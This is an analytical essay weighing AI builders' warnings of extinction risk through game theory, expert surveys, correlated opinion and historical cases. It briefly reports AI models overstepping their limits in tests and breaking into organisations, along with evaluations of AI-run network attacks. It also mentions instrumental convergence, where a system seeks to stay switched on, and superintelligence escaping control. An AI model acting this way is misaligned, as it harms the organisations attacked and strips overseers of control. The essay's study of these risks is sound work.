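Someone who takes a risk with humanity keeps the profit, while most of the harm falls on other people. AI Impacts describes a hypothetical person who can either release the largest model yet or cancel the project, which would be a huge blow to her career. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will destroy humanity. If she values humanity's future at ten times her career, a 1% risk to it matters to her only as much as losing a tenth of her career, so she releases the model. If cancelling would end her career, she would have to value humanity's future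 at least a hundred times as much as her career to cancel.

Competition makes stopping even less attractive, because somebody else may build the same thing anyway. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each pause or race. Their leaders value survival at 100 points. They also get points for profit: 20 each if both pause, 30 each if both race, and 60 for a company that races alone, while the one that paused gets none. The chance of ruin is 5% if both pause, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. Ruin is worth nothing to anyone, so

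payoff = chance of survival × (100 + profit)

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 114 each | A gets 80, B gets 128 |
| **A races** | A gets 128, B gets 80 | 91 each |

If B pauses, A gets 128 by racing and 114 by pausing. If B races, A gets 91 by racing and 80 by pausing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. So both race and get 91 each, although they would have got 114 each if both had paused, and both know they are running a 30% risk of ruin.

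Continuing to build is therefore only weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its warnings. Leaders in this position would keep building and ask for rules that bind everyone, which is roughly how Axios described the companies in September. Altman similarly warned in November that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking.

Leaders could ask for regulation without being sincere about the risk. But while they can excuse continued building by saying that stopping alone is pointless, they can't use that excuse to oppose a rule that also binds their competitors. OpenAI and Google's opposition to California's SB 1047 therefore counts against their sincerity more than their continued building does.

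The result also depends on how much the leaders care about survival. If they value it at 1,000 points instead of 100, A should pause whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 969 points by pausing and 848 by racing. If B races, A gets 800 by pausing and 721 by racing. So the objection has some force against leaders who claim to put humanity far above profit. To justify racing, they need to believe their own company adds little to the danger, or even reduces it.

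Suppose A's leaders believe their company is so careful that the chance of ruin would be 18% if both companies raced, compared with 20% if only B did. Racing is now worth about 845 points to them and pausing 800, so even leaders who care enormously about survival should race. If B is racing, they should join only if they put the chance of ruin with both racing below about 22%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and A's leaders are the ones estimating it.

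### A convenient belief

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic thought it could not lead on safety with theory alone and had to build advanced models itself. Three years later, according to Mint, the company presented its share sale to investors as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really grasped what was at stake. He called joining the race an arrogant gamble, because it takes extraordinary confidence to conclude that there is no better course. He also told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help people at Anthropic justify pressing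 ahead.

Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the listing and keep more than $18 billion. People who would be that rich if they kept building have a strong incentive to believe that humanity needs them to build. They may believe it sincerely. That would be a knowledge bias, which giving up some of the money would not correct. Hinton seems to have recognised the temptation in himself. When he left Google, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

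The belief that one's own company is the most careful is also suspiciously common. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and people who had lost confidence in OpenAI founded Anthropic. Each new company added a competitor to the race its founders were worried about. If the leaders of all three companies think theirs is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong.

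None of this proves that Anthropic is wrong about itself. One company may well be more careful than the others, and its staff would then be right to say so, however much they earn. They could make the claim easier to believe by saying in advance what would persuade them to stop, and by letting someone else judge whether it had happened. Anthropic's February policy makes pausing depend on whether the company has a significant lead, but it is hard to know who is ahead when companies withhold their best models.

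## What builders know about the risk, and how to count their agreement

A sincere warning shows what the speaker believes, so its value depends on what the speaker can know. An engineer who designed a dam knows how thick the wall is and what the instruments inside it recorded last winter. She knows much less about how many people would die if it burst in thirty years, because that depends on who builds houses in the valley and whether people heed the sirens. If she warns that the dam will burst and kill thousands, listeners have better reason to trust her about the condition of the wall than about the number of deaths.

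AI builders are in a similar position. They see unpublished test results and know from daily work how companies make the models. But a warning about extinction is also a long-range forecast of how governments, armies and everyone else will react, and building AI doesn't obviously make anyone better at such forecasts.

### What people inside the companies can see

AI companies keep some of their findings to themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), for example, cites a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so readers of that version know less than the people who wrote the report. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6.1 Astra overstep its limits in tests before the company shelved it, but the public learned of this from the press.

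This advantage doesn't last. Companies publish many of their results when they release a model, and a researcher who resigns stops seeing unpublished ones. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he can't have learned anything about the models of 2026 from working there.

Builders also know how the work is going. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI companies have "unmatched data on—and expertise in—their own workflows". Research staff at the leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding. Nobody is better placed to say how much time this saves, which matters a great deal for predicting recursive self-improvement. Builders also see the systems' weaknesses, such as GPT-6's failure on some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

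But someone who knows how to train a model may still not know what it will do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, inside knowledge should lead an honest builder to give a wider range of risk estimates, possibly from very low to very high.

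Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction within ten years at 12.5%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by then, a 50% chance that it escapes control if they do, and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone. She may know a lot about the first step and something about the second, but the third depends on factories, armies and governments she has never worked with. Even if her first two estimates are exactly right, the total risk falls to about 1% if the right figure for the third is 5%, and rises to over 22% if it is 90%.

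### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about such risks since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

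One question was how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

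Few of these respondents were the builders who gave the warnings of September 2026. The leading companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew on, so their researchers are probably under-represented. The survey is therefore better evidence of how far the worry extends beyond those companies than of how common it is within them. It is also limited evidence about the people who didn't reply, so in principle the share of all invited researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere between about 5% and 95%.

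O'Donovan and colleagues got a very different impression when they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 9% misinformation, and 11% malicious use. About 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

The two results are compatible. A homeowner might worry most about damp, put the chance of a fire at 1% and still insure the house against fire. Similarly, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents called fake information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. They also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current one.

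*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with AI experience to find out where such disagreement comes from. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

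The people in industry were the most likely builders in the sample, and they were no more worried than the academics. But there were fewer than 20 of them, and they may not have worked at companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the safety researchers, no more than about ten people, had taken part in the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety concepts were more concerned. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

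Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than people who can't, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field also had each participant read one of four short passages, most of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This suggests that missing information isn't the main reason for scepticism, although five minutes of reading is a weak test of that.

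Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds on 24 kinds of risk. The panel estimated that, if organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

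A "catastrophe" in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of financial loss. A very bad year of cyberattacks could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these percentages are not estimates of extinction risk. Some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, but Saeri and colleagues report the answers only in aggregate, so the results do not show what the builders on the panel thought.

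The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity in a short period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave about 2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that includes industry leaders, academics, economists and superforecasters. The panel expects slower progress than many builders do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert still did not expect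 AI to outperform the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work until 2050, assuming it happens this century.

### Is p(doom) more than a guess?

People quote many of these figures side by side as though they measured the same thing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets out the conditions attached to three builders' estimates, which differ as much as the surveys do:

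| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Impacts' median respondent | Extinction or similar loss of power | None given | 10% |
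| Saeri and colleagues' panel | For example, a million deaths from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years | 21.5% |
| Median expert in the 2022 tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 12% |

Irving's 50% is much higher than Hubinger's 10%, but Irving set no deadline. If he thinks the danger will be spread over the next century, the two men might agree about the next ten years. Williams's figure would be little guide to the risk if governments acted.

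Some critics think such numbers are worthless because there is nothing to calculate them from. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the results overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey and attributes part of the criticism to the organisation's earlier descriptions of the method, which it says were too brief.

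The survey answers partly support the critics. In the latest survey, researchers expected an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same thing, the date was 2098. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by any route was 5%, but a different group of respondents gave 10% for extinction through people failing to control AI, which is only one of the routes. People who had worked out these numbers carefully would be unlikely to disagree in this way.

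Reports can also misstate what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that rapid AI progress had happened by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of such progress. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

But a policymaker who refuses to estimate a risk still makes a judgement about it when she decides whether to act. Suppose a minister can spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and she turns it down because she says the risk is too uncertain to estimate. The measure would have been worth its price at any risk above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. Unless she doubts that the measure would work, or has a better use for the money, she has acted as though the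 risk were lower than that, and nobody has been able to question the figure because she never stated it. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a panel that argues more generally that stating and updating likelihoods helps anyone who has to act under uncertainty.

A p(doom) is most useful as a rough indication of how large the risk is. The difference between 10% and 12% means nothing, but a government should act differently if the risk is 10% than if it is one in a million. One of Hanania's readers similarly argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. Another noted that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, governments would be wrong to treat those forecasts as a reason to do nothing.

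### How their short-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, but the same people also made forecasts about the next few years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts' forecasts were closer.

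That comparison leaves out the advances that did not happen. A fair score has to include them, because someone who gave every advance a 90% chance would look brilliant if judged only on the ones that came true. Even so, 9.7% is low enough to suggest that a good record in politics and economics did not prepare the superforecasters to forecast AI.

By 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts did. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Institute asked both groups how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, so nearly all the progress the experts had expected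 over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

So when a panel of outside experts expects slower progress than the builders do, the panel isn't necessarily right. But these are forecasts of what AI can do, not of how dangerous it will be. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn to write software and still be right that it won't kill anyone, or can predict every benchmark correctly and know nothing about how governments will respond to a crisis. The experts in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did and also saw more danger in it. That justifies giving their view of the danger only a little more weight, because the two forecasts take different skills.

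### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand witnesses

Suppose a warning from one well-informed person has a likelihood ratio of 2, so that it doubles the odds of danger. Ten independent warnings of this kind would multiply the odds by 1,024, raising odds of 1 to 1,000 to roughly even. A thousand would make the danger almost certain, but an open letter with a thousand signatures doesn't, because the signers have not reached their views independently.

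If a thousand travellers weigh the same suitcase on one faulty scale, their readings will differ a little, depending on how each of them puts it down. Averaging the readings removes those differences but leaves the scale's error. One reading from a different scale can help reveal that error, which more readings from the first scale would only repeat.

The same reasoning gives a way to count opinions. Let r be the average correlation between people's judgements, or more exactly between their errors. It is 0 if everyone errs independently and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. If each person's expected squared error is 1, then averaging n people leaves an error of

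r + (1 − r)/n

The first part is the shared error, which averaging can't reduce. The second is the individual error, which shrinks as more people join. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of independent people who would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation r of 0.3, a thousand people count as 1,000/300.7, or about 3, independent witnesses. Ten people already count as 2.7, so the other 990 add less than one, and a million people would still count as about 3. Nobody has measured r for opinions about AI, so 0.3 is only an example. But even at 0.05 a thousand people count as about 20, and at 0.01 they count as about 91.

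Worried builders are likely to make related errors, for several reasons. People join safety teams because they are already worried about AI, so a team's agreement partly reflects who applied. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several spoke openly about extinction, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were overrepresented.

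Colleagues also influence one another. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, found that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the others. The Institute may have hired people who were already pessimistic, or its staff may have become pessimistic while working there. Either way, agreement among ten of its employees would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people from ten different organizations.

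People who have never met can share an error if they have read the same things. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models AI Impacts' question word for word, and the models gave the same figure as the median researcher. The most likely explanation is that the models learned from text that often repeats that figure and the arguments behind it. Many researchers have read the same books, essays and surveys. The Delphi method deliberately shows experts one another's answers, which helps them correct misunderstandings but makes their final agreement less independent.

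The optimists' errors are probably related too. Engineers who think AI could kill everyone are less likely to take a job speeding it up, so those who remain tend to be confident. Many of them own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, and work with colleagues who do too. If r is 0.3 among them as well, a thousand reassuring engineers also count as only about 3 independent ones, so neither they nor the people who signed a warning can outweigh the other group by numbers alone.

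Adding signatories from a separate group strengthens a list more than adding the same number from a group already on it. If 500 signatories come from one group and 500 from an unrelated group, and r is 0.3 within each, together they count as between 6 and 7 independent opinions, about twice as many as a thousand signatories from a single group. The 2023 extinction statement had this kind of variety, since professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology signed it alongside the heads of AI companies. But those professors could not have tested an AI model's abilities themselves. If they signed because AI scientists they respected had warned them, their signatures mostly reflect those scientists' opinions.

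## How earlier warnings from builders turned out

Goldman thought a good track record might be the best reason for a layperson to trust an expert. Scientists and companies have warned and reassured people about their own inventions for decades, and many of those statements were about smaller dangers that people could later check.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the first atomic bomb, worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Their fusion would release energy, and if that heated the surrounding air enough to make it react too, the reaction could spread around the world and kill everyone.

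Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. The forum user undefined314 quotes the passage. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946 as a secret report, LA-602.

The physicists compared how fast nitrogen fusion would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out.

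Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nuclei with enough energy would react every time they touched. Even under these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to such temperatures.

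"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air. But it also called for more research, because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Hans Bethe was more confident in 1991, when he said the work had "put the question really at rest".

The physicists wanted the bomb to work, which might have tempted them to dismiss the risk that it would ignite the air, but they would have died with everyone else if they were wrong. Their calculation was secret, so outsiders could not check it at the time. Any physicist can check it today, and the much larger hydrogen bombs that followed did not ignite the air either.

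Bomb designers got other calculations badly wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons would, because a form of lithium they had thought would hardly react added to the explosion. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had some protection against that kind of surprise because they assumed the worst about nitrogen. AI builders can't protect their estimates of extinction risk in the same way, because nobody has equations that predict whether a superintelligence would escape control.

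### The forecast of an arms race

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory warned the US government that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would start in earnest no later than the morning after America first revealed the bomb (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even.

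The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected this to take about twenty years. But the Soviet stockpile did not match the American one until the 1970s, so the scientists had predicted parity much too early.

They based their forecast on things they knew well. The basic physics was common knowledge, Russian scientists had understood its implications by 1940, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was likely to have uranium. They didn't mention the spies sending the project's secrets to Moscow, who also helped the Soviet Union catch up.

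Some of their other predictions were less accurate. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, but the first test was about that powerful. They feared that a country might feel an overwhelming temptation to strike first, but no country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed.

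Franck and his colleagues had little obvious reason to exaggerate. They had helped build the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, and they were now asking their government not to use it on Japan without warning. They suggested demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island instead. The project's authorities were so angry that they blacked out some sentences in the report.

The scientists thought a surprise atomic attack could ruin the chance of an agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. The United States bombed two cities without first demonstrating the bomb, and no such agreement followed. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to one.

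### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and the signers feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

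Two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the technique, so they were delaying their own research. But scientists also stood to gain from restraint, because politicians might leave them alone if they wrote their own rules. Stanford and the University of California later earned more than $250 million from patents on the technique.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, including special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US government issued guidelines the following year.

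The feared epidemics did not happen, either because the precautions worked or because most of the experiments had never been very dangerous. In 1979 American researchers reported a direct test in which they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret signing the letter.

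The government began to relax its rules around the same time, and ordinary laboratories then did these experiments in enormous numbers. No epidemic followed. This is better evidence that most of the work was safe than the clean record of the 1970s, when scientists were especially careful. But it does not show whether the most dangerous experiments would have been safe without strict precautions, because those experiments still require them.

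The 1974 warning was therefore probably too broad. It also did little harm, since it delayed only some of biologists' experiments, by seven months, when nobody knew how dangerous those experiments were.

### The cigarette makers' reassurance

Outsiders warned about cigarettes, and the makers denied the danger. By 1953, several studies had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. That December, Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused cancer.

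The heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York the same month and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954, most of them published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to pay for research, and wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

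Cigarette companies' whole business depended on smokers believing that cigarettes were safe, so they would probably have published much the same advertisement whether or not cigarettes caused cancer. The advertisement was therefore very weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers could have learned far more from the experiments on mice.

At least one company also had reason to doubt that smoking was safe. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for his employer in February 1953 and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

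Richard Doll and his colleagues followed tens of thousands of British doctors for half a century and found that lifelong smokers died, on average, about ten years earlier than non-smokers. In 2006 an American judge ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades.

The tobacco companies' dishonesty shows how long an industry can go on reassuring people against the evidence, though it does not make Huang or Zuckerberg wrong about AI. Smoking killed people one at a time, so Doll could prove the companies wrong by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody could do such a study of extinction.

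### The language model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and said it was not sure this was the right decision. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the seven people who wrote the announcement.

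In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics, who claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was only trying to generate hype. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created a popular tool for building AI models, was among those who called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little by withholding GPT-2.

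OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each version before the next one came out.

The studies gave the warning some support. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from the model's samples, as a real propagandist would. Another team showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

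But when OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Withholding the model would not have kept the technology from determined people for long, since OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies.

Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 model since November 2019, and no disaster has followed. In 2026, OpenAI's *Our principles* called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". OpenAI now makes money by releasing far more capable models, so it has an interest in seeing its early caution as excessive, but it seems to be right in this case.

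OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was more accurate as a forecast about later models. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly reported banning people who used its newer models for propaganda and scams, both of which it had worried about in 2019.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Amodei's own company held back a model from general release. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model so far. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the company as attributing the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave the model first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

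Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but it also got a lot of publicity for having a model that sounded too powerful to sell. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, published the same month, reported the charge, which Kayser-Bril also makes, that such fears distract people from present harms.

Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown* that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". He pointed out that Anthropic had switched off an important protection in its test, and that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could. But he also credited the company with "admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, and passed on a friend's argument that without government oversight nobody can tell justified panic from advertising.

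A government body, the UK AI Security Institute, did test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, but one success is enough to show that the model can finish the attack.

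In May the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find in June. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models exploit software flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools.

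These results support Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws much better than its claim about finding them. They also show that the warning was more than advertising, though it could have been good advertising too.

The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and could not say whether well-defended ones were safe. Months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which showed that real networks were at risk too.

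The test provides very little evidence about extinction, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone would expect models to get better at hacking, and so would Kapoor and Narayanan, who think society can manage the danger. It is stronger evidence against the view that AI was too weak to carry out a long attack by itself.

Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws was also about a model it had already tested. The claim's accuracy gives people some reason to believe the company's next description of a model, but much less reason to believe its forecasts about superintelligence, which nobody has built.

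Outsiders can make these checks only if companies let them. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that the Institute had been unable to test that model before its release. Anthropic had never left the Institute out before. Three days later, Amodei made his promise to admit outside evaluators.

### Why the cases don't give a success rate

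There are far too few of these cases to work out how often builders' warnings come true. Even if somebody had picked four warnings at random and one had come true, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. It is also unclear how to count the cases, because GPT-2 was a false alarm if the warning was about that one model, but not if it was about language models in general.

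These cases are not a random sample either. People still read the Franck Report, which the historian Wellerstein (2012) calls "a classic of the nuclear age", partly because its main forecast came true. Other engineers have surely written worried memos about products that turned out to be fine, but hardly anyone remembers those memos. The cigarette makers are famous because they lied, while thousands of companies have truthfully told customers that their products were safe.

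A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts, and then look like a false alarm. Suppose builders give 100 warnings, 40 of them about real dangers. People take precautions after 32 of those 40, because the evidence is convincing, and after 20 of the other 60. The precautions always work.

| | Real danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **People take precautions** | 32 warnings, no disasters | 20 warnings, no disasters |
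| **People ignore the warning** | 8 warnings, 8 disasters | 40 warnings, no disasters |

Only 8 disasters happen, so someone looking back would think that 8% of the warnings were right, when 40% were. Counting only the 48 warnings that people ignored raises the estimate to about 17%, since 8 of them come true, but this is still too low because people acted on the most convincing warnings.

It is equally easy to make the opposite mistake and credit precautions against a danger that never existed. Anyone who gives a false warning can claim that the precautions saved everyone, just as a man who bangs a drum every night to keep wolves away can say it works because none have come, even if there are no wolves within a hundred miles.

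Telling these situations apart takes other evidence. Researchers can test the danger directly, as they did with the mice in 1979, or see what happens after people drop the precautions, as with GPT-2. Sometimes the damage starts before anyone has done enough to stop it, as it did with CFCs.

None of these methods can confirm a warning about extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it was right. Every old prediction of extinction therefore looks like a false alarm, even if a sensible person made it.

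Builders who warn of distant risks also make nearer predictions that people can check. Amodei, for example, fears that AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027. If they gain that ability by then, his other warnings will deserve more attention. If they don't, he may have been wrong, or the companies may have slowed down as he asked.
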